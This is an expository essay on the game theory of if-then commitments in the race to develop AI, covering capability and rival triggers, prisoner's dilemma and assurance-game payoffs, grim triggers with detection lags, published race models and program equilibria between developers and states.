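# If-then commitments as strategies in the race to develop AI

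## What an if-then commitment is, and when keeping it pays

In an if-then commitment, or conditional commitment, a player announces in advance that it will take a particular action if a stated condition is met. In the development of artificial intelligence (AI), the players are companies and states, and the action is usually restraint, such as adding safeguards, holding back a product or stopping work on stronger systems.

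In the race to develop AI, the frontier is the highest capability any player has reached. The leader is the player ahead in capability, and a laggard is a player behind. Racing means developing at full speed, pausing means not advancing capability, and pacing means advancing only as fast as safety work does. A player defects when it keeps developing while others hold back, or when it breaks a commitment to hold back.

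The best-known formulation comes from Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024): if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In his main example, the condition, or "tripwire", was a model that could coach a malicious amateur to a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He imagined an amateur with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer could release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and had to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer unable to do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice meant pausing once warning signs appeared. Karnofsky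 saw the form as a compromise that people could sign whether they expected the capability soon or not at all.

That formulation is no longer current, and its author, Karnofsky, has moved away from the way many people read it. He joined the AI developer Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, opposed getting responsible developers to slow down alone while others would not, and said this had never been the plan. The 2024 text did allow for an "escape clause" that might let a developer drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them came close to building more capable models. But the headline formula has no such exception, and critics replying to the post on the forum LessWrong had taken the promise to be unconditional. They and Karnofsky disagree partly about what the "if" refers to.

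### Triggers and strategies

A capability trigger makes a rule apply once AI reaches a stated capability or level of danger. A rival trigger makes a rule apply if other players pause, or lapse if they race. Karnofsky's tripwire is a capability trigger, and adding the escape clause gives a rule that combines both kinds. Company policies have also used both. Anthropic's older policy paired capability levels with safeguards and a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

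Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, calls a rule of this kind a strategy. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player does in every situation it could face, as opposed to a single action. The idea goes back to John von Neumann. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that in 1928 von Neumann described games as sequences of moves, then reduced them to one stage at which every player picks a strategy.

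Many models of AI races use a simpler strategy, a fixed level of safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each of two states chooses a safety level of 1, which means a pause, or 0.85, which means a race with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. Each state then keeps its level whatever the other does. A single number like that cannot express an if-then commitment, which specifies how an action changes with the situation.

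Suppose a developer can see whether the danger is low or high, and whether its rival is pausing or racing. That makes four situations with two possible actions in each, and so sixteen strategies. Three of them matter most:

| Strategy | Low danger, rival pauses | Low danger, rival races | High danger, rival pauses | High danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger only | race | race | pause | pause |
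| Rival trigger only | pause | race | pause | race |
| Both triggers combined | race | race | pause | race |

Which of these a self-interested developer would actually keep to depends on the payoffs.

### One choice each

Take two developers, A and B, who each choose once between pausing and racing. The payoffs are below, A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
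| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If either developer races, there is also a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with 0. A lone racer can therefore expect 4(1 − p), and two racers can expect 1 − p each. If both pause, each still gets 3.

A best reply is the action or strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4(1 − p) by racing, so racing is better only when p is below 1/4. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 − p by racing, so racing is better unless disaster is certain (p = 1).

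When p is below 1/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the best reply to anything the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, though both would be better off if both paused. At p = 0.1, each expects 0.9 if both race and would get 3 if both paused. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attribute this view of the race to people who want their own side to race for artificial general intelligence, and they reject it. They argue that racing raises several risks and makes rivals more likely to race, so it is not in a player's own interest.

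Above 1/4 the game becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Pausing is now the best reply to pausing, so an agreement to pause together is self-enforcing, meaning that it holds without an outside enforcer. Racing is still the best reply to racing, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has this form, which they call a trust dilemma.

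How much A must trust B before pausing depends on p. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing gives A an expected 3q and racing gives 4(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q). Pausing is at least as good when q ≥ (1 − p)/(3p). A must therefore be about 78 percent sure that B will pause if p is 0.3, 50 percent sure if p is 0.4, and 33 percent sure if p is 0.5. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for a lone defector, 0 for the player it leaves behind, and 1 each if both defect. With those payoffs, pausing is at least as good if the other state has at least a one in nine chance of pausing. The figures are invented, but they support the general point that verification can be far from perfect when a joint race is much worse than joint restraint. Askell and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, likewise consider the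 stag hunt an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt.

We can use these results to compare the three strategies in the earlier table, counting danger as high when p is above 1/4. The best reply is to race when danger is low, whatever the rival does, and to match the rival when danger is high. The combined rule prescribes this, and it is the only one of the sixteen strategies that is a best reply in all four situations. A rule with only a capability trigger fails when danger is high and the rival races, because its owner pauses and gets nothing while the risk remains. A rule with only a rival trigger fails when danger is low and the rival pauses, because its owner pauses too when it would rather race.

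In this example, pausing alone is never a best reply, however severe the disaster is. Suppose disaster lowers each side's payoff by a further D. The value of p above which A does better to pause when its rival pauses falls from 1/4 to 1/(4 + D), or 1/10 when D = 6. But if the rival is already racing, the extra loss doesn't affect A's choice, because A faces the same p whether or not it races. This result assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that the winner's safety level determines the risk. In their model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe, so they find that pausing is the best reply even to a racing rival if catastrophe is bad enough.

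The example also assumes that both developers prefer a joint pause to a joint race, which they may not. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Game theorists call that ordering deadlock, and neither player in it has a reason to want mutual restraint. However, players also accumulate risk over the whole race. Once the maximum risk passes about 0.13, mutual safety has the higher total expected payoff, although unsafe development is still the tempting choice in every round.

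Karnofsky's 2026 post raises a related doubt about real companies. He says the present race doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some developers not far behind the frontier would see one company pausing alone as an opportunity. But any player in a prisoner's dilemma would too, so this doesn't settle the matter by itself. The answer also depends on whether those developers would rather have everyone pause than everyone race. If they wouldn't, a promise to pause when they pause gives them nothing they want.

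### Threats, promises and commitments

So far A and B have chosen without seeing each other's move. An announced rule matters more when one side can respond to the other. The economist Thomas Schelling defines the terms for this case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An ordinary commitment fixes a player's course of action, so it has the force of a first move. A threat fixes a player's reaction, because the player declares that in some contingency it will do something it would clearly prefer not to do. If the player would want to do it anyway, Schelling prefers to call the declaration a "warning". A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and the parties need one whenever their agreement leaves an incentive to cheat.

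Suppose B announces, "I will pause if you pause, and race if you race." A then moves, and B sees the move before choosing its own. The statement about racing is a warning at every p, since racing is B's best reply to a racer anyway. When p is above 1/4, the statement about pausing also just describes B's incentives, and A only has to understand them. When p is below 1/4, it is a promise that B will want to break as soon as A has paused.

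A threat or promise is credible if its maker would still want to carry it out when the moment came. The formal test is subgame perfection, which requires the players' strategies to be best replies to one another from every point in the game onward, including points the players do not expect to reach. Nash equilibrium alone can include threats that fail this test. Suppose p is 0.5, so that a lone racer expects 2 and two racers expect 0.5 each, and B announces that it will race whatever A does. If A believes this, it races too, and neither can do better given the other's plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But B's plan fails the test, because if A paused, B would get 3 by pausing and expect only 2 from racing. The only subgame-perfect outcome is that both pause. At p = 0.1, B's promise to pause fails the same test, because B would expect 3.6 from racing against a paused A. A foresees this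 and races.

In that last case, B is worse off because it is free to choose. If it could bind itself, A would pause and both would get 3 instead of the 0.9 they now expect. Schelling illustrates this with a privilege of corporations, the "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that could not be sued would be unable to borrow money or sign a contract that others would trust.

A player can bind itself by reducing its own freedom of action, changing its future payoffs or manipulating risk, according to Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014). Schelling's examples include staking a reputation, contracting with a third party, and handing the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. A published policy that its author can rewrite at any time does few of these things. One of Karnofsky's critics on LessWrong objected that a company has not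 committed to pausing if it can change the commitment. By Schelling's definitions the objection is sound, except to the extent that a reversal would damage the company's reputation. Such a policy can still be useful when p is above 1/4, because a player then only has to make its incentives known.

An unconditional pause can also work, if it is binding. With p at 0.5, a rival facing a developer that cannot resume gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it pauses. But the rival may judge the risk differently. If it believes p is 0.1, it expects 3.6 from racing, so it races and the developer gets nothing. A rival trigger protects the developer against that mistake. Katzke and Futerman describe the corresponding device for a trust dilemma, in which one player credibly commits to cooperate on condition that the other does. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the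 payoffs when survival is at stake. They put more weight on verification, which leaves the payoffs alone and makes defection visible.

Visibility also matters when wording a trigger. Schelling warns against tying punishment to a limit that isn't objectively defined, because both sides will want to avoid the punishment when the time comes, and a vague limit lets them. He recommends tying threats to overt acts, even harmless ones, such as carrying weapons when their use is hard to police. A capability trigger has the same weakness when the danger threshold is uncertain, because a developer that would have to pause has an incentive to find that its model falls just short. For triggers based on a rival's actions, Katzke and Futerman suggest one suitable overt act, which is building the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need.

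### Repetition and the detection lag

When p is below 1/4, then, a joint pause needs either a binding promise or the prospect of future rounds. In the repeated version of the game, p is zero, the case least favourable to restraint, and A and B play round after round with no fixed end. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient player. The factor can also stand for the chance that the race will still be going next round.

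Both developers now follow a grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the first observed defection and never again after it. The if-then commitment is to pause as long as neither has seen the other race, and to race forever once either has. Because the response depends on observing the defection, it is delayed by the detection lag, the time between a rival's change of conduct and others learning of it. If this lag is k rounds, a defector races alone for k rounds before the other responds.

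A developer that goes on pausing gets 3 in every round. One that defects gets 4 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that. Defection therefore gains 1 per round during the lag and loses 2 per round from then on. Discounted to the present, the gain adds up to (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) and the loss to 2δᵏ/(1 − δ). The commitment is worth keeping when the loss is at least as large as the gain:

1 − δᵏ ≤ 2δᵏ, which means δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

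| Detection lag k (rounds) | Lowest discount factor that sustains the pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

If the other side reacts in the next round, even fairly impatient developers will keep to the pause. If it takes three rounds to react, the discount factor δ must be more than twice as high for them to do so. δ can be read as the chance that the race continues for another round, so if each round has a one-in-three chance of ending the race for good, δ is 2/3. The pause then holds with a lag of two rounds, where δ² is 0.44, but fails with a lag of three, where δ³ is 0.30.

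The punishment is credible in the basic sense, because a developer whose rival will race forever gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. But Schelling observes that once a threat has failed to deter, both parties have an interest in undoing it. Here, both would gain by forgiving the defection and going back to 3 each, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from defecting. One false alarm also ends the pause for good. Finally, the strategy fails if both developers know which round is the last. Each will race in that round, so neither has a reason to pause in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

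Schelling saw that players can sometimes turn a single exchange into a repeated one. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both be tempted to cheat. If they split the sum into a series of small gifts, neither risks more than one instalment. A pause in AI development that the parties renew in short steps has the same structure, provided each can check on the other between steps.

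Even so, repetition does not remove the problem of trust. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt, as it does in this example when δ = 0.8, the lag is one round, and each developer chooses at the outset between the grim trigger and racing forever. Two grim-trigger players collect a total of 15 each, and two racers collect 5 each. A racer that meets a grim-trigger player gets 8 and leaves the other with 4. Both pausing and both racing are again equilibria, and a developer should choose the grim trigger if it thinks there is at least a one-in-eight chance that its rival has chosen it too. With a lag of three rounds, this threshold rises to about 48 percent.

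## Race models in which each side chooses once

A grim trigger needs a race with many rounds, but the model that began the formal study of AI races has only one. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because only the winner builds an AI.

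A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, and a higher μ means that skill counts for more compared with risk-taking. Full precautions lower a team's score by one point, which is a lot if μ is 1 and very little if μ is 10.

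Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows either team's capability. In equilibrium both choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se, the difference in value between its own success and its rival's. But the team already wins half the time, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e), capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity, e, rises. It also falls as teams join, with s = μ/(ne) for n teams, because each team wins less often and so has less to lose by making its wins unsafe.

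### Knowing a rival's capability

If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e), again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams therefore choose less safety than strong ones, which have less need to compromise on it.

If both sides' capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the size of the lead, Δ. The laggard can overtake by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. When enmity, e, is 1, losing is worth nothing to the laggard, so it will try this whenever the leader's safety is above Δ. To make overtaking pointless, the leader has to lower its safety to Δ. A leader that is 0.2 ahead then accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. At lower enmity, the leader can keep its safety as high as Δ/e, because the laggard still gets some benefit from losing if there is no disaster.

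The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is dangerous when the two teams turn out to be close, and the chance of that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/μ. Private knowledge is dangerous when the winner is weak, which happens only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks with 1/μ². Public knowledge is therefore the riskier of the two at high μ and full enmity, though lower enmity can reverse the order, as in the last row.

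Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model to include luck. Two states compete, and a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race more decisive the more a small lead improves those odds. States that learn each other's capabilities may find a wide gap and compete less, or find a narrow one and cut safety sharply. Sharing this knowledge is riskier than keeping it private only when the race is highly decisive. When luck plays a larger part, openness is safer because a close rival gains little by cutting safety.

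Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases include examples of both effects. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was narrowly behind the Soviet Union in space, and it sped up. In the missile race of the same years, Soviet leaders exaggerated their secret arsenal, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built intercontinental missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers picked one for each combination of a small or large gap and open or secret capabilities.

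These results concern what teams know about capability. They do not count against monitoring rivals' conduct, which any rival trigger requires, because no team in any of the three regimes sees a rival's safety level before setting its own.

### What a fixed safety level leaves out

In these models, all the teams choose at once. A team's plan can depend on capabilities, which chance determines before play begins, but not on what another team does. No team can watch a rival, wait for a warning sign or respond to a defection, so an if-then commitment is not a possible strategy.

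In the story that Armstrong and colleagues use to motivate their equilibrium, teams do have time to respond to one another. Each team trims its safety a little, then a little more as the others do the same. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a dynamic process could replace the jump straight to equilibrium. With time to respond, a team could offer to stop trimming if the others stopped, but the model does not include that option.

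The omission makes a large difference in the two-team case with μ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team whose rival chooses full safety does best at about 0.82, where it wins two times in three and has an expected payoff of 0.54, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with a continuous range of safety levels instead of two options.

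Now suppose that team A can bind itself before B chooses, and that B can see the commitment.

| A's commitment | A's safety | B's safety | A's payoff | B's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Full safety, whatever B does | 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 12% |
| Full safety if B chooses it, otherwise 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

Even the unconditional commitment benefits A. B wins more often against a more cautious rival, so it has more to lose by making its wins unsafe, and it becomes more cautious too. The conditional commitment is better for A and removes the risk altogether, because B gets 0.50 by complying and at most 0.25 by doing anything else. It works only if A can see B's choice and then act on it, which the model leaves out.

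*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyzes a game of the same general kind and reaches a result like the one in the second row. In this game, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

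The same account reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. This is a commitment to a course of action, whereas a rule about what the company will do if competitors speed up would need a second move.

### A race or a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale with a choice between a race and a moratorium on superintelligence. The leading state has a capability gap Δ over the laggard, and technological uncertainty σ determines how easily luck can override the gap. If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability

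P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a level of s = 0.85. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, lies between 0 and 1. Both states lose C if either loses control of the technology. C can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues did not allow for this. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ measures the advantage gained by racing.

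Suppose the laggard pauses. If the leader races, its chance of winning rises from P to some higher value R, and the extra wins are worth (R − P)W. But each win now carries a probability 1 − s of turning a payoff of 1 into −C, which costs the leader R(1 − s)(1 + C). Pausing is at least as good as racing when that cost is at least as large as the gain:

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

Now suppose the laggard races. If the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls from P to some lower value S. In the wins it keeps, it removes the danger, a benefit of S(1 − s)(1 + C). In the wins it gives up, the danger stays the same, because the laggard is racing. But a safe outcome, which has probability s, now belongs to the laggard, and that costs the leader (P − S)sW. Pausing is at least as good when

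C ≥ sW(1 − P)(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Between these two thresholds, the leader's best reply is to match the laggard by pausing if it pauses and racing if it races. Adding 1 to each threshold and dividing the second by the first gives s × exp(B), and the region exists when this is greater than 1. With s at 0.85, σ must be below about 0.92. At higher values of σ the order of the thresholds reverses, but both are then negative, so the leader should pause whatever the laggard does. So unless pausing is always best for the leader, there is some range of C in which it should pause only if the laggard pauses.

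With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, the leader wins with probability 0.73 if both states do the same thing, 0.92 if it races alone and 0.38 if it pauses alone. Its thresholds are 0.39 and 4.31. The laggard's thresholds, which come from the same formulas with P in place of 1 − P, are much higher, at 2.79 and 13.42. The laggard would probably lose if both states paused, so it has more to gain from racing and less to lose by breaking the pause.

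| Cost of losing control, C | Leader's best reply | Laggard's best reply | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | race | race | both race |
| 0.39 to 2.79 | match | race | both race |
| 2.79 to 4.31 | match | match | both pause, or both race |
| 4.31 to 13.42 | pause | match | both pause |
| Above 13.42 | pause | pause | both pause |

The middle row is an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. At C = 3.5, for example, the leader expects 0.73 from pausing and 0.30 from racing if the other side pauses, but 0.05 from pausing and 0.10 from racing if the other side races.

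If the lead Δ is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the leader should pause at any C and doesn't need a rival trigger. The laggard still races when C is below 3.93, hoping to overtake a cautious leader. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. More uncertainty makes restraint easier, because racing then gives a smaller advantage. With Δ back at 0.1 and σ doubled to 0.2, the laggard's thresholds fall to 1.19 and 2.94.

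Matching is the best reply over wide ranges of C, but neither state can adopt it as a strategy. Roussel and colleagues list the single round of choices as a limitation of the model and expect a sequence of moves to be more realistic.

Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the laggard chooses first and the leader sees that choice and replies before the race is decided. When C is between 0.39 and 2.79, the leader prefers to match the laggard's choice, so its threat to race and its promise to pause are both credible without any binding device. The laggard expects 0.27 from a joint pause and 0.23 − 0.15C from a joint race, so it pauses. The change in timing therefore lowers the minimum C for a joint pause from 2.79 to 0.39. Other models include observation and response from the start. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every date, and in *Racing to Ruin*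 (2026), a firm that knows its rival has stopped can prefer to stop too.

It is hard to say where real states fall in the table. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence concerns the direction of change and doesn't show whether governments put C nearer to 0.4 or to 4.

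The model's "moratorium" is also weaker than the word suggests. A state that pauses can still win, so even if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, and the laggard's 0.27 is its chance of being that one. If a moratorium stopped both states, each would get the value it places on the status quo, and the thresholds would change. The model also assumes that the race ends with the first success, so only the winner's precautions count. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption in their game and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, because safety is then a public good and each side contributes too little to it.

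### Trust in the winner

Each threshold plus 1 is proportional to the winner's advantage, W. In the numerical case, a fall in W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's thresholds from 2.79 and 13.42 to 1.65 and 9.10. Enmity plays a similar part in the older model.

W depends partly on what a winner could do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers. If they are right, W is lower than advocates of racing suppose. W also depends on what a winner would want to do, and the leader may be able to reassure the laggard about its intentions. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. They mainly want to avert a preventive war by a frightened rival, but they note that the same fear could push rivals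 into reckless development.

One model is a signalling game in which state A is about to gain a decisive lead. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. An aggressive A would gain V by exploiting the lead, and state B would lose L. B can prevent this by starting a war in which each side loses c, which is less than L. Before B decides, A can send a signal that reduces its own payoff by m. Whether the signal works depends on when A incurs that loss.

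If A pays at once and can't recover the money, the payment doesn't show whether A is restrained or aggressive. Both types want to avoid a war, and the aggressive type gains more from being left alone, so it will pay any amount that the restrained type would pay. Fixed payments in later years fail for the same reason.

A signal that "ties hands" penalizes A only if it exploits its lead. This can work if the penalty, m, is at least as large as V. In that equilibrium both types of A send the signal and neither exploits the lead, so the signal doesn't reveal A's intentions, but B no longer needs to know them. The penalty may be too small, though, because it is usually a loss of reputation, and a state that no longer depends on others may not care much about that.

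Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that A pays in advance and recovers by keeping its word, although m must again be at least V. For instance, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might be worth little compared with the gains from a decisive lead, and a state with such a lead might be able to take them back by force.

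A restrained state may also change, through new leaders or because power alters its aims. Patell and Guest calculate that B will hold back from war only if p ≤ c/L, where p is the probability B assigns to such a change. If exploitation would be ten times as bad for B as a preventive war, a risk above 10 percent makes war the better choice. The calculation assumes that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its lead, so it applies when the penalty is smaller than V. A penalty of at least V would restrain even a state that had turned aggressive.

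In the moratorium game, reassurance can help even if it is far from complete. Suppose the laggard thinks that a winning leader would exploit its lead with probability q, and that the laggard would then lose everything (W = 1) but otherwise nothing (W = 0). Its expected W is q, and in the numerical case its lower threshold is 3.79q − 1. At C = 1, it will join a leader that pauses if q is no more than about 0.53. The leader's thresholds don't change, because they depend on what it fears from a victorious laggard, but at C = 1 its best reply is already to match the laggard's choice. A joint pause therefore becomes an equilibrium at a value of C where a distrustful laggard would have raced. A joint race is also still an equilibrium if q is above about 0.14. Below that, the laggard does better to pause even if the leader races, so the joint pause is the only equilibrium.

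## Binding commitments that refer to each other

The conditional commitments described so far work because one side moves second and can see what the other has done. Suppose instead that developers A and B simultaneously bind themselves to the rule "I pause if you pause, and race if you race". Both comply with the rule if both pause, but also if both race, so the rule doesn't determine which will happen.

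Some pairs of rules are worse, because no outcome satisfies both. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No two prices can each be $50 below the other. The same problem arises if A promises to match B's action and B promises to do the opposite of A's.

### Rules that respond to rules

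Each rule depends on an action that the other rule has yet to determine. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoids this circle by having each player submit a computer program to act for it. Each program can read the other's text. In the race, each developer could submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, pause; otherwise, race." This program only has to compare two files, so it doesn't need to predict what the other program will do.

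In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a 10 percent risk of disaster, two pausing developers get 3 each, two racers expect 0.9 each, and a lone racer expects 3.6 and leaves the other with 0. If both developers submit the program above, the texts match and both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program races and B gets at most 0.9. The two programs therefore form a Nash equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Unlike a grim trigger, the program can punish a deviation in a game played only once.

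Kalai and colleagues extend the idea from programs to any commitment device, such as a contract or an agent with fixed instructions. In their model, each device specifies an action for every device the rival might choose, rather than for every action the rival might take. Commitment is voluntary, so a player can act without using a device, and the rival's device then can't respond to which action that player picks.

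Their example for the prisoner's dilemma is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. If pausing counts as cooperation and racing as aggression, A's expected payoffs are as follows.

| A's choice | B uses a flexible device | B uses a tough device | B has no device and pauses | B has no device and races |
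|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible device | 3 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Tough device | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| No device, pause | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No device, race | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The flexible device is never worse for A than the alternatives, and it is better when B has one too, so both using it is an equilibrium. Both being tough is also an equilibrium, but A loses nothing by switching from tough to flexible. Unlike in the assurance game, A doesn't have to trust B, only the devices.

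The general result is a "folk theorem", game theorists' term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of voluntary devices that makes every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs an equilibrium. A pair is feasible if some combination of actions, or a lottery over combinations, produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In this race, that minimum is 0.9.

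In the proof, each player submits a proposed lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposals match, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers decides the outcome, so neither player can bias the draw. If they don't match, both players take their fallback actions. Tennenholtz had proved a narrower theorem in which players randomise separately. Joint lotteries help when the players should do different things. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, both players get 2 if both fight, but if only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Tossing a joint coin to decide who gives way earns each player 5 on average, while randomising separately earns each at most 3.125.

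The theorem also allows lopsided deals, which is a problem. A lottery with a one-in-three chance that both developers pause and a two-in-three chance that A races alone is worth 3.4 to A and 1 to B. B would get only 0.9 from a joint race, so this deal is an equilibrium too. Binding devices therefore make a joint pause possible, but the developers still have to bargain over its terms.

### Rules that don't have to be identical

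Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because it races if the rival's file contains even one extra space. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that instead search for a proof, up to some maximum length, of what the other will do. In the AI race, one such program would race unless it found a proof that its rival will pause, and another would pause unless it found a proof that its rival will race.

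Two copies of the first program pause, while two copies of the second race, even though the second sounds friendlier. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if one can prove that a short enough proof of a statement would make the statement true, then one can prove the statement. For two copies of the first program, a proof that they will pause would make them pause, so the proof exists and they find it. For two copies of the second, the same reasoning yields a proof that they will race. When Critch and colleagues put the first case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, some 95 percent expected the proof search to fail and the programs to defect.

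A third program, the closest to "I pause if you pause", pauses if it can prove that its own pausing implies its rival's, and otherwise races. Two copies of it also pause, which settles the opening puzzle. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could behave similarly, without outside enforcement, after thoroughly inspecting each other's policies, culture and staff. They also warn that institutions which cooperate only because they don't understand each other may defect once they do. On this view, developers should adopt the more guarded rule before they let others inspect them.

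### Disclosing secrets on condition

So far each developer has known the other's payoffs. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton let players hide facts about themselves, and let each player's commitment device control what the player discloses as well as how the player acts.

In the main example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and if country 2 refuses, the two go to war. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to verify the army's strength would discover the weak point, which country 1 could then attack.

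For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. If country 2's army is strong, it wins with probability 0.6, so it will accept a share of 0.5 (0.6 minus the cost of war). If its army is weak, it wins with probability 0.2 and will accept 0.1. If country 1 thinks the two equally likely, it expects 0.6 from offering 0.1 and 0.5 from offering 0.5. It therefore offers 0.1, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 1 then expects 0.3 and country 2 expects 0.5, although both would do better if they divided the territory 0.4 to 0.6. Proving its strength wouldn't help country 2, because country 1 would raise its offer only to 0.5, which country 2 already expects from war, and would learn from the proof where to strike.

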